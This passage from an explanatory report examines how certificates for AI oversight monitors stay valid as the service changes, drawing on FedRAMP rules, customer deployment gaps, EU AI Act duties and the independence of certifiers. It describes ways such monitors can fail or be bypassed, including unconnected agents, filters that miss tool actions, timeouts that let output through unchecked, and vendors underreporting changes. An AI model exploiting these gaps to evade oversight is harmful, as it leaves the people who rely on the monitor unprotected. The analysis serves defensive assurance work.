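| The judging model | A model supplier updates the model but keeps its name | The vendor or its supplier |
| The model's instructions | An engineer adds a sentence about ignoring test data | The vendor |
| The threshold | It rises from 0.7 to 0.8 after complaints about false alarms | The vendor or the customer |
| The rules | An analyst adds a pattern for a new kind of password | The vendor or the customer |
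| The suppliers | Backup traffic moves to another model company | The vendor |
| The AI systems it watches | Customers' agents start using a new model | Customers and model makers |

The last row describes a difficult case for a certifier, because the monitor's detection rate could fall while its code, and therefore its hash, stays the same.

### FedRAMP's traditional route

The US government's FedRAMP programme has dealt with changing cloud services since 2011. Its traditional route, Rev5, is named after the edition of the government's security control catalogue that it uses. An independent assessor tests the service, then a federal agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service's use.

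Under FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025), the vendor scans its operating systems, web applications and databases for known flaws every month, then uploads an inventory and a list of weaknesses with plans for fixing them. Every year, an assessor checks a core set of controls and any others affected by changes, and must cover every control at least once in three years.

Significant changes, meaning those likely to affect the system's security or privacy, had a separate procedure. If an oversight vendor wanted to add a judging model, it would have analysed the security impact, discussed it with the agency and written a request. An assessor would have written a test plan, and the agency would have approved the request and the plan before the vendor changed the service. The assessor would then have tested the changed service, and the agency could have told the vendor to fix it or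 return to the old version.

This gives customers a lot of control, but it is slow. FedRAMP (2025) reported that initial authorisations had been taking more than a year and sometimes almost two, and that little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the need for permission was also one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. An oversight vendor under the same rule might keep its certified monitor on last year's model while giving its other customers a better one.

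White House policy, as quoted by FedRAMP, now favours letting vendors release changes without advance government approval, as long as agencies can still see what is happening. In February 2026, FedRAMP began letting vendors notify agencies of changes instead of asking permission.

### FedRAMP 20x

The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies less on written descriptions and more on evidence that computers can collect and read. Its requirements, called key security indicators, are short statements that should be true of a service. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists several dozen, such as "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored."

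The vendor sets up automated methods for checking each indicator. The number required depends on the certification class, which runs from A (entry level) to D (the most demanding). Under the rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June, a Class C service needs at least two methods per indicator and must report at least six months of results. Class D requires four methods and 18 months of results. Vendors supply much of the evidence in a standard format that an agency's software can process.

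The checks also run often. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires Class C vendors to check the state of their machines and software at least every three days, and parts of the service that aren't machines, such as written procedures, at least every three months. Vendors must treat any out-of-date statement in their security record as a vulnerability and fix it. By that standard, a web page that still advertised version 4.2 after the service had moved to 4.9 would be a defect.

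Continuous checks haven't replaced outside assessors. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires a yearly independent assessment for Classes B to D. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* also called for assessors to examine the vendor's automated checks, since a faulty check could wrongly report success every three days.

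The FedRAMP 20x route has only just opened. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the AI search company Perplexity had received the first full Class C certification. Seven products held Class A, none held a full Class B or D, and nearly 100 were going through the process, including some from Anthropic. Several others, including ChatGPT, hold certifications from the pilot. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

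A certificate can also lapse because the requirements change while the service stays the same. FedRAMP (2026) decided in June that monthly scanning was no longer sufficient. Its new rules on vulnerabilities apply to every certified service from 7 December 2026, and after 7 March 2027 it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow them.

### Which indicators would help an oversight customer?

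Many of the indicators would be useful for the invented monitor, though none of them measures the quality of a judgement.

| FedRAMP indicator | What it could show about the monitor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logging changes | When the model, instructions or threshold changed | Whether the change made detection worse |
| Redeploying instead of modifying | Engineers release numbered versions and don't edit the live monitor | Whether the new version is as good as the old one |
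| Automated testing during deployment | Every version went through tests | Whether the tests included realistic harmful cases |
| Checking integrity with cryptography | The running files match the approved ones | Whether the approved files detect harm |
| Monitoring supply chain risk | The vendor learns of security flaws in suppliers' software | Whether a supplier's new model judges differently |
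| Securing information | Stored sessions are encrypted | Whether the monitor understood them |

Encryption is easy to check automatically because the correct setting is known in advance. A program can check every database and report any that has encryption switched off. If it ran every three days, it would check the settings of a service that changes weekly at least twice per version. A program can't check the monitor's verdicts this way, because it has no correct answers to compare them with.

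FedRAMP requires evidence both that a measure exists and that it works. In its firewall example, the vendor confirms that the blocking rules are in place, then shows that they block traffic, perhaps with figures on how much was blocked. Similar figures for the invented monitor would look reassuring even if it had broken. If its detection rate fell from 95% to 40%, its daily flags would drop only from about 100,094 to 100,039. Chance alone could easily move the daily total by several hundred.

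However, the same figures are good evidence about false alarms. Because nearly all flagged actions are harmless, the share of actions flagged is almost equal to the false alarm rate. If that share jumped from 1% to 3% after an update, an automated check could report the change within hours. A certifier could therefore use software to monitor the false alarm rate and focus its own effort on checking detection.

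### Which changes should count as material?

A material change is one large enough to put an earlier assessment in doubt. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has the most detailed rules on this, and sorts significant changes into three types:

- Routine recurring changes are part of daily operations and need no notice. Examples include small software repairs and updates to security signatures, the patterns that security tools search for.
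- Adaptive changes happen less regularly but bring no substantial new security risk. The vendor reports them within 10 business days after finishing.
- Transformative changes could alter the risk enough to need a thorough assessment. The vendor gives notice 30 business days before starting, sends its final plans 10 business days before, and reports again after finishing the change and after checking it.

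The vendor decides which type applies and keeps records of its reasoning, which FedRAMP can ask to see. A change of certification class falls outside this system and requires a new assessment.

These types work badly for a monitor, because FedRAMP wrote them to protect government data. Its examples of adaptive changes include adding a model to an approved AI service, as long as customer data doesn't reach a new service. The traditional procedure required an agency to approve that change in advance. Under the new rules, an oversight vendor could add a judging model that catches 60% of harmful actions and report it up to two weeks later. The vendor might not have to give any notice of raising the threshold, since it could describe the change as routine tuning. Moving stored sessions to another data centre could count as a transformative change, even if every verdict stayed the same.

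An oversight certifier would need to classify changes by their likely effect on verdicts. Material changes should include a new judging model, a higher threshold, rewritten instructions and removed rules. Adding a rule that can only block more actions is different, because it can't make the monitor miss something it used to catch. It can raise the false alarm rate, but the share of flagged actions would show that.

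### Retesting after each material change

When a material change happens, the certifier can test again. At 400 new harmful cases per test, repeating the full test every week would take 20,800 cases a year for one kind of harm. Even FedRAMP doesn't always require a full reassessment. When a vendor applies for certification, its independent assessment must be no more than three months old, but an assessor can update one that is up to nine months old by reviewing only what has changed since.

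The most efficient way to compare detection is to send the same unseen cases to the old and new versions. Suppose version 4.2 catches 380 of 400 and version 5.0 catches 370. If the certifier had tested each version on a different 400 cases, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large by chance about 14% of the time. Using the same 400 lets the certifier look at the cases on which the versions disagree. If there are 20, and version 4.2 was right about 15 of them, equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

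This requires the vendor to keep version 4.2 running, which may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn the model behind it. Retesting also depends on the vendor reporting the change. A vendor facing a fee and a delay has a reason to call a change routine, or to split a large change into several small ones. The certifier can make splitting less useful by comparing every new version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the version just before it.

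### Sending hidden cases through the live service

Instead of relying on the vendor's reports, a certifier can test the service continuously. Suppose it sends the invented monitor 20 new harmful cases a day, mixed in with ordinary traffic. At a detection rate of 95%, the monitor should miss about seven of the 140 cases in a week. The certifier could investigate whenever the monitor misses more than 14 in a week, which would happen by chance about once in four years if the detection rate were still 95%.

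Continuous testing detects a broken monitor much more reliably than one that has become slightly worse. If an update cut the detection rate to 80%, the certifier would have a better than 99% chance of noticing within a full week of testing. If the rate fell only to 93%, the chance in any one week would be about 7%. The certifier would need about 1,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller drop. Testing that many would take more than seven weeks, and by then the vendor would have released another seven versions.

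Keeping the cases hidden is also difficult. Only one in 100,000 of the invented monitor's real actions is harmful, so an account that sent 20 harmful actions a day would need to send about two million harmless ones to look normal. At one cent per check, that would cost $20,000 a day. The certifier could spend less by recruiting 200 customers who each let it insert one case into their traffic every ten days. This would also test the service that real customers receive, including any undisclosed differences between versions.

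The inserted actions would have to be actually harmless, with invented data and a destination the certifier controls, because some will get through. Each customer's security team would need a way to find out afterwards that an alert was a test. Somebody would also have to write 7,300 cases a year, covering new kinds of harm as they appear, or the test will slowly become outdated even though it runs continuously.

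### Public version logs

Customers need to know what has happened to a service since it was certified. FedRAMP's public marketplace offers a partial precedent. According to FedRAMP's changelog, since July 2026 each product page has shown a history of certification events and any formal plan to correct problems. Since November, the page has also listed the outside services the product uses and whether each is certified.

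An oversight vendor could publish a similar log that lists, for each version, the date, which parts changed, the hashes of the model and its instructions, the threshold, and whether the certifier has tested that version. A customer investigating a theft on 9 June could then see that the vendor had changed the judging model on 8 June. With FedRAMP's quarterly reports, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as listing transformative changes and incidents, the customer might have to wait until the end of the quarter for this information, and the report might not mention the model change.

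The vendor may leave changes out of the log, and it can't record a supplier's change that it doesn't know about. Detailed entries can also help attackers, who could infer from "now detects customer lists hidden in images" that the monitor missed them the day before. The vendor could publish the date and hashes of each change immediately and the description a month later.

### What about urgent fixes?

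Suppose staff discover that the invented monitor completely misses one method of stealing data, and that attackers are using that method 20 times a day. If the certificate required the vendor to give 30 business days' notice before fixing this, about 840 attempts would go unblocked in those six weeks, and customers would be less safe because of the certificate.

Releasing the fix immediately has risks too. If a hastily written rule raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%, reviewers would receive 200,000 extra alerts a day and might miss more real problems than the rule caught.

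During an emergency or incident, FedRAMP lets a vendor make any significant change, even a transformative one, without advance notice. The vendor must still notify everyone concerned, supply the usual documents afterwards and complete an appropriate assessment. Many urgent fixes wouldn't need this exception, because signature updates already count as routine.

The emergency rule sets no deadline for the later assessment, so a busy vendor could leave it for months. Vendors may also be tempted to call every change an emergency. A certifier can limit both problems by setting a deadline and publishing the number of emergency changes. A vendor that had 40 emergencies among 52 updates would give customers reason to be suspicious.

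### A validity clause for the invented monitor

The conditions in a certificate need to be specific enough for the vendor and certifier to agree on when one has failed. During the second 20x pilot, FedRAMP found that clearly defined failure criteria were among the things that made reviews much faster. For the invented monitor, the certifier might write:

> 1. This certificate covers version 4.2 of the monitor at a threshold of 0.7, with the models, instructions, rules and suppliers listed in Annex A, when it watches the kinds of agent listed in Annex B. It expires after 12 months.
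>
> 2. The vendor may add rules that only block more actions. The certificate covers the resulting versions as long as the monitor flags no more than 1.5% of all actions in any week.
>
> 3. Any other change to the items in Annex A, or any change of threshold or owner, is material. The vendor must tell the certifier at least 10 business days beforehand. The certificate does not cover the changed service until the certifier completes a review. For changes that could affect verdicts, the review includes a comparison with version 4.2 on at least 400 unseen cases for each kind of harm.
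>
> 4. In an emergency, the vendor may make any change at once, but it must tell the certifier and all customers within 24 hours. The public register will show the certificate as "under review". If the certifier has not completed its review within 15 business days, the certificate is suspended.
>
> 5. The certifier sends the live service 140 hidden harmful cases a week. If the monitor misses more than 14, the certifier will suspend the certificate unless it finds an error in its own test within five business days.
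>
> 6. The vendor must enter every change in a public log on the day it takes effect.

A Type 2 report would support conditions 3 and 6, because its auditor checks whether engineers followed the approval procedure throughout the year. The hidden cases in condition 5 are a fallback for catching changes that nobody reported.

Condition 3 would be hard to meet for a vendor that builds on someone else's model. A vendor that used OpenAI's free filter, for example, might break the condition without knowing it whenever OpenAI upgraded the model. The vendor could look for a supplier that offers fixed model versions and promises notice before withdrawing them. If it can't find one, the certifier should leave detection out of the certificate or state that the result applies only to the dates of the test.

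The conditions also don't solve the problem of customers' agents changing. Annex B could name the models those agents used in March, but many customers will have replaced those models by autumn. The certifier could keep the hidden cases current by running them on the newest agents, which would at least reveal a large drop in the service's performance.

Frequent material changes would leave gaps in the certificate's coverage. If the vendor replaced its judging model every month and each comparison took two weeks, the certificate would cover the service only about half the time. The vendor could close the gaps by finishing each comparison before release, but customers would then wait two more weeks for every non-emergency improvement.

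## Does the certificate cover how a customer sets up and uses the service?

A certificate for the invented monitor covers the service as the vendor runs it. It remains valid even if a customer connects only some of its agents, leaves blocking switched off or lets alerts pile up overnight.

Under what cloud companies call shared responsibility, the vendor protects the systems it runs, and customers are responsible for how they configure and use them. A storage company has to keep intruders out of its data centre, for example, but a customer can still make a folder of medical records public by mistake.

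### Customer-side controls in a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 reports list "complementary user entity controls", the steps the vendor assumes its customers take. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report on a British hosting company, is written for readers who understand these controls. The auditor concluded that ANS's own controls had worked for a year, provided that its customers' controls had worked too, which the auditor did not evaluate. A sales page that says only "SOC 2 report available" omits this condition.

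In an example from Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, a vendor's report assumes that each customer removes access for employees who leave. The vendor gets a clean opinion, but nobody has checked whether the customer did so. On an oversight service, a former employee's account might still be able to change the monitor's settings. The audit firm Linford & Co notes that a vendor's contingency plan covers only the vendor's own operations, so customers need their own plan for an outage.

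The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) therefore tell auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits. The companion *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise customers to look for gaps in a provider's report that matter for their use, and to record how they have configured the service.

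A customer using the invented monitor must meet five conditions. The customer must send all its agents' actions through the monitor and make sure that the monitor checks tool actions as well as text. The customer must also make sure that the thresholds suit the use, that the agents stop safely if the monitor doesn't respond, and that someone acts on alerts in time.

### Does everything pass through the monitor?

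Suppose a customer has five equally busy agents and has connected four of them to the monitor. The monitor covers 80% of the customer's agent actions. The vendor can't discover the gap from its own records, because the fifth agent never contacts the service. Only the customer, or an assessor with access to the customer's systems, can check for unconnected agents.

Comparing the customer's logs with the service's verdicts reveals only the routes around the service that an agent has already used. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), a podcast episode for software testers, recommends also testing for unused routes. A background task may still have permission to call the AI model directly, so the tester tries such a call and confirms that the system blocks it. The same test works for tools, for example by checking whether the agent's account can bypass the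 gateway and reach the email server directly.

Neither check finds an agent that nobody knows about. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to see whether the customer has a way to detect unapproved AI services, including internal bots and tools that staff built without writing code.

### What can a filter see from each position?

An agent works in a loop. It sends the conversation to a model, the model calls a tool, the tool returns a result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Customers can place a filter at several points in the loop. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents* compares these points for Datadog. In a managed agent, a cloud company such as AWS runs the loop, so the customer has fewer places to put a filter.

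| Position of the filter | What it can see | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | The user's request, the operator's instructions and any earlier conversation | The model acting on a harmful request |
| Before a tool runs | The proposed action and the whole conversation | The action |
| After a tool runs | The tool's result and the whole conversation | The model reading the result, though the tool has already acted |
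| Before the final answer | The answer and the whole conversation | A harmful answer, though every tool has already acted |
| Inside a managed agent's tool function | The details and result of that one call | A call or result that looks harmful without any context |
| Around a managed agent | The request going in and the answer coming out | A harmful request or answer, but none of the tool actions in between |

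In the earlier example, a support agent proposes to email a customer list to an outside address. A filter inside the tool function would receive the address and the list but not what the user had asked for, so it couldn't distinguish theft from a legitimate request. A filter on the final answer would receive the whole conversation, but only after the email had been sent.

Matsuzaki suggests that new customers start with the checks on tool results and final answers, because together they catch the most critical failures. That is sensible advice for an agent that mostly reads documents, but if the agent sends email, it leaves out the check on actions before they run, which is the only one that could stop a message. If the certifier measured 95% with that check turned on, the result doesn't apply to a customer who followed this advice.

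An assessor can verify where the customer has placed the service by staging a forbidden action with invented data for each of the customer's tools, then checking that the service issued a verdict before the tool ran. The vendor can also check its logs for customers whose requests never include a proposed tool action, and warn them.

### Do the settings match the ones the certifier tested?

AI Guard lets customers choose a sensitivity from 0, the most aggressive, to 1, the most lenient. Matsuzaki used 0.85 in a demonstration. If a customer of the invented monitor raised its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 because staff complained about false alarms, the certifier's detection rate would no longer apply, even though the customer was still using the certified version.

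The certifier can reduce this problem without writing more test cases. If it can see the monitor's raw scores, it can use the same 400 cases to calculate the detection rate at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and publish all three. Customers can then see how much the detection rate falls if they choose a more lenient setting.

Only the customer can judge which setting suits its agents. AI in Testing Daily recommends running the filter on safe conversations, borderline questions and risky exchanges of several sentences, in a mode that logs its verdicts without blocking. The longer exchanges matter because surrounding text can change a score sharply.

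A customer may forget to turn blocking on. The vendor knows which customers have it on, and the certifier could ask what share of customers that is. If it is only 40%, a certificate for the service "with blocking turned on" describes a setup that most customers don't have.

### What happens when the monitor does not answer?

The monitor may be down or overloaded, or may take longer than the customer's software is set to wait. Datadog's documentation gives a typical response time of under 100 milliseconds for AI Guard. But in Matsuzaki's demonstration, six checks on one request added between 1.46 and 2.16 seconds each, or more than ten seconds in all. An application that waited only one second for each verdict would have timed out on all six checks. The product was still in preview then, so it may have become faster since.

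What the agent does next depends on the customer's code. Matsuzaki's post includes a simplified sample for AWS's guardrails. If a check fails while blocking is on, the sample withholds the tool's output. In detection-only mode, it passes the output on and records that the guardrail detected nothing, so a failed check looks the same as a clean one. If the guardrail's identifier is missing, the sample passes the output on unchecked and gives no error, even with blocking on. Matsuzaki wrote the code to illustrate a point, but developers often copy samples into real products.

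The customer can test this before launch by making the monitor time out mid-conversation. The application should stop, record the failure and send nothing unchecked. The vendor can test its own standard integrations the same way, and a certifier should include those, but neither can test code the customer wrote.

If all agents stopped whenever the monitor was unavailable, and it was unavailable 0.1% of the time, they would be idle for nearly nine hours a year. Customers can reduce this by deciding whether each action needs to wait for the monitor. An agent might continue to read help pages during an outage but wait before it sends money or deletes files.

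### Does anyone act on the alerts?

How quickly someone must respond depends on the harm. Staff who change an exposed password an hour later may still prevent any damage, but they can't take back a leaked customer list. If the monitor only raises alerts, a person has to step in before the harm is done. If it also blocks the action, staff use the alert mainly to find out what went wrong and prevent another attempt.

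With a managed service, the certifier can test the vendor's reviewers by staging alerts. With any other service, the customer's own team responds, so the customer has to organise the test. It could stage 30 alerts over a month, including some at night and on holidays, and measure the time from each alert to the first useful action, not counting automatic acknowledgements. If staff responded in time to 27, the on-time response rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%.

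The customer also needs enough staff to review false alarms. If the monitor checks 50,000 actions a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewing those 500 false alarms at one minute each would take more than eight hours.

### Why 95% detection can mean 68.4% protection

Suppose the customer with five agents uses the monitor only for alerts, and its staff act on 90% of them in time. The share of harmful actions that it stops is:

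> 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684, or 68.4%

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 200 come from the unconnected agent and never reach the monitor. Of the other 800, the monitor misses 40 and flags 760. Staff respond too late to 76 of those and stop the other 684. The customer therefore fails to stop 316 harmful actions, only 40 of them because the monitor missed them.

Even a perfect monitor would raise the result only to 72%. Connecting the fifth agent instead would raise it to 85.5%. If the customer left the fifth agent unconnected but had the monitor block flagged actions automatically, the result would be 76%, provided every check finished in time.

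The calculation assumes that the three rates are independent. This means that harmful actions are no more common in the unconnected agent than in the others, and that staff respond to real alerts as quickly as to other alerts. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, the unconnected agent may also be unmaintained, which could make harmful actions more likely. If half of all harmful actions came from it, the customer would stop only 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90, or about 43%, of them. The 95% was also measured on cases the certifier invented, and the monitor may do worse on real ones.

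### What EU law asks of suppliers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, roughly the companies that put those systems on the market under their own names. Suppose a company builds the invented monitor into an agent it sells for screening job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

*Article 25* of the amended AI Act (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk) requires the company and the monitor's vendor to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think tank report, explains that providers who rely on other companies' products could not otherwise fully meet their obligations.

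The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mainly describes suppliers that help develop a model, for example by training or testing it, and doesn't mention live monitoring. But the article itself covers any "tools, services, components, or processes" that a high-risk system uses, which seems broad enough to include a monitor. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

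The article doesn't require a certificate or a minimum detection rate. For the invented monitor, a useful agreement might cover test results for each kind of harm, known weaknesses, notice of new judging models, and access for the company's own tests. A certifier's report could supply some of this. Since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, breaking the rule can also lead to fines.

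A company that only uses the hiring agent is not its provider, so this rule doesn't cover a monitor it adds for itself. But a customer can become a provider by accident if it uses the monitor's logs to rate its employees' performance, because that would make the monitor a high-risk system. The vendor would then have to share documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand. A vendor that has ruled them out still needs the written agreement if a provider builds the monitor into a high-risk system.

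### Could an oversight service be a safety component?

An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside conformity assessment. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law firm Arthur Cox, discussing the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that only the AI Act's definition applies, even if a product law defines "safety component" differently.

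A monitor that stops an agent from setting a dangerous dose on an infusion pump would probably qualify, but one that stops an agent from leaking customer lists probably wouldn't, because a leak doesn't normally endanger anyone's health or safety. A monitor that protects databases is harder to classify, since the definition doesn't specify whether a company's data counts as property.

The provider sets the system's intended purpose, so a vendor's description of its monitor matters. But calling the monitor a convenience doesn't exempt it from the rules if its failure would endanger health and safety. If the pump's manufacturer sells the monitor with the pump under its own name, the manufacturer becomes the provider and takes on the main duties.

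The amendments moved factory machinery out of the part of the Act that applies in full, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

The European Union postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including the written agreement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It isn't clear whether replacing the judging model in a built-in monitor would be a significant change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on suppliers' responsibilities and on modifications.

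Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume they meet the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

### Should certifiers assess the service, each deployment, or both?

A deployment is one customer's use of the service, with its own agents, settings and staff. Suppose the vendor has 300 customers. An assessment of the service costs $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit. Checking the five conditions at one customer takes an assessor ten days at $2,000 a day, an invented figure.

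| What the certifier assesses | Total cost | Average per customer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service | $300,000 | $1,000 | Whether any customer uses it properly |
| All 300 deployments | $6 million | $20,000 | How well the monitor detects harm |
| The service and all deployments | $6.3 million | $21,000 | Whether either has changed since |
| The service and 30 random deployments | $900,000 | $3,000 | Whether a customer outside the sample uses it properly |

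For comparison, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for bringing certain high-risk systems into line with the Act. This estimate covers compliance rather than certification, but the cost also arises separately for each system.

Measuring detection once for all customers, and separately checking whether each customer's settings match the test, takes less work than measuring detection again for each customer, which would require 400 new cases every time. Assessing only the deployments makes little sense, because every customer would then depend on a detection rate that nobody had checked.

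The random sample would mainly help the vendor and the certifier. If all 30 deployments were set up correctly, they could be 95% confident that no more than about one in ten of the 300 was badly set up. If 12 of the 30 had left blocking turned off by mistake, the vendor should probably change its default setting.

For most customers, a certificate for the service plus a self-check should be enough. The certificate would list the five conditions, and the vendor would supply staged test actions and a monthly summary of each customer's settings, timeouts and unanswered alerts. The customer would add its own count of agent actions, which the vendor can't know.

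A separate deployment assessment is worth paying for when a customer wants to remove another safeguard. If a bank plans to stop requiring human approval for its agent's payments because the monitor checks them, $20,000 is little to pay to learn that one payment route bypasses the monitor. The bank would have to repeat the assessment whenever it added an agent or a payment tool, even if the vendor had changed nothing.

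## Who checks the certifier?

A customer that relies on a certificate can't repeat the certifier's tests, so it has to trust that the certifier was competent to run them and would have reported a bad result. Other organisations check certifiers on both points, though they check some kinds of certifier much more closely than others. In nearly every scheme, the vendor still chooses and pays the certifier.

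### From accreditation body to vendor

For ISO certificates, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the US, assesses the certifier, and the certifier assesses the vendor. The accreditation body's assessors read the certifier's procedures and a sample of its files, and watch its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and evaluate one another.

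The standard a certifier must meet depends on what it certifies.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Competence | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems, such as those under ISO/IEC 27001 | The certifier defines the knowledge each role needs and shows that its staff have it | It can't certify a management system that it advised on in the past two years, and the people who did the audit don't decide on the certificate |
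| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Similar, and testing must meet the relevant standards for laboratories | It can't design, supply or maintain what it certifies, or sell its clients advice on it; again, someone else makes the decision |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 | Adds knowledge of AI, and rules on how long an audit should take | Builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 |

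ANAB recognised its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. In September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for such certifiers, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 has shown only that it can assess how a company manages AI. Certifying that the hypothetical monitor blocked 380 of 400 attempted data leaks would mean certifying a service, so ISO/IEC 17065 would apply. An accreditation body would also need a published scheme to judge the certifier against, and no public scheme yet covers such results. In the meantime, a certifier could hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, sell detection tests that no accreditation body has reviewed, and put its logo on both reports. Customers should therefore check what a certifier's accreditation covers as well as whether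 it has one.

The ban on advice could cause trouble for newer schemes. Under AIUC-1, a separate audit firm decides whether to certify the applicant, but it relies on tests by AIUC, which has already advised that applicant.

SOC 2 and C5 reports don't depend on this kind of accreditation. Licensed accountants sign SOC 2 reports, and another accounting firm normally reviews a sample of their work every three years. The reviewers know auditing but may know little about language models. Germany's BSI doesn't check C5 reports.

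### Why the fee matters

ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises that a client's payment to its certifier is a potential threat to impartiality. It requires certifiers to manage that threat but still allows clients to pay them.

Suppose a certifier charges the monitor's vendor $300,000 a year and would normally keep it as a client for five years, earning $1.5 million. If refusing a certificate carries a 50% chance of losing the client to a rival, an honest refusal costs the certifier $750,000 on average. If an inspector re-examined one certificate in ten and caught every false one it saw, the penalty for a false certificate would have to exceed $7.5 million for an honest refusal to be more profitable.

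Most certifiers probably never make this calculation, and their reputation and professional pride give them reasons to be strict. The pressure is also usually subtler than a request to lie. A certifier can please a client by agreeing to a narrow scope, writing slightly easier test cases, or classing a few borderline misses as harmless.

Customers often can't see whether any of this happened. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies and outside evaluators generally negotiate individual, confidential contracts, and that companies sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

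### An experiment with pollution auditors

There is good evidence on what happens when the assessed company can no longer choose its assessor, though it comes from industrial pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial there with 473 plants. The trial moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to a new system in which they did not choose their auditor, and left the other 240 under the usual one.

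Under the new system, plants no longer picked their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers back-checked some plants by returning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

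Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. They evidently already knew how to take a correct reading, so better training would have helped them little. It may also do little for a competent certifier that is afraid of losing a client.

The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the pool or the back-checks. There is also no evidence that AI certifiers falsify results on anything like the scale in Gujarat. The incentive carries over best, because a vendor that chooses and pays its certifier has the same influence over it as a plant had over its auditor.

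Back-checking carries over less easily. Gujarat had a numerical legal limit, and an engineer could measure the same chimney again. To back-check the monitor, a second certifier would need 400 new cases of comparable difficulty, and the vendor would have to keep the tested version running. Suppose the first certifier reported that the monitor blocked 95% of attempts, or 380 out of 400. If the true rate was 80%, the second certifier should see only about 320 blocked attempts and would easily catch the exaggeration. If the true rate was 92%, it should see about 368, and two honest tests can differ by 12 through chance.

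The clustering of false readings suggests a cheaper check. If a public register listed 100 certified monitors and a suspicious number had scored just above the pass mark of 95%, an inspector could first visit the certifiers that reported those scores.

Plants in Gujarat also couldn't opt out of the audits, because the state required them. But an oversight vendor that dislikes the certifier it is assigned can buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from another one, or go without. Random assignment would work only if a law, or enough large customers, required it.

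### A seal that bad websites wanted more

Even an honestly issued certificate can mislead if untrustworthy companies are the ones that apply for it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared popular websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites spread unwanted software or sent spam to people who signed up.

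SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites, so the seal was a reason for visitors to be slightly more wary. Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnLine, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

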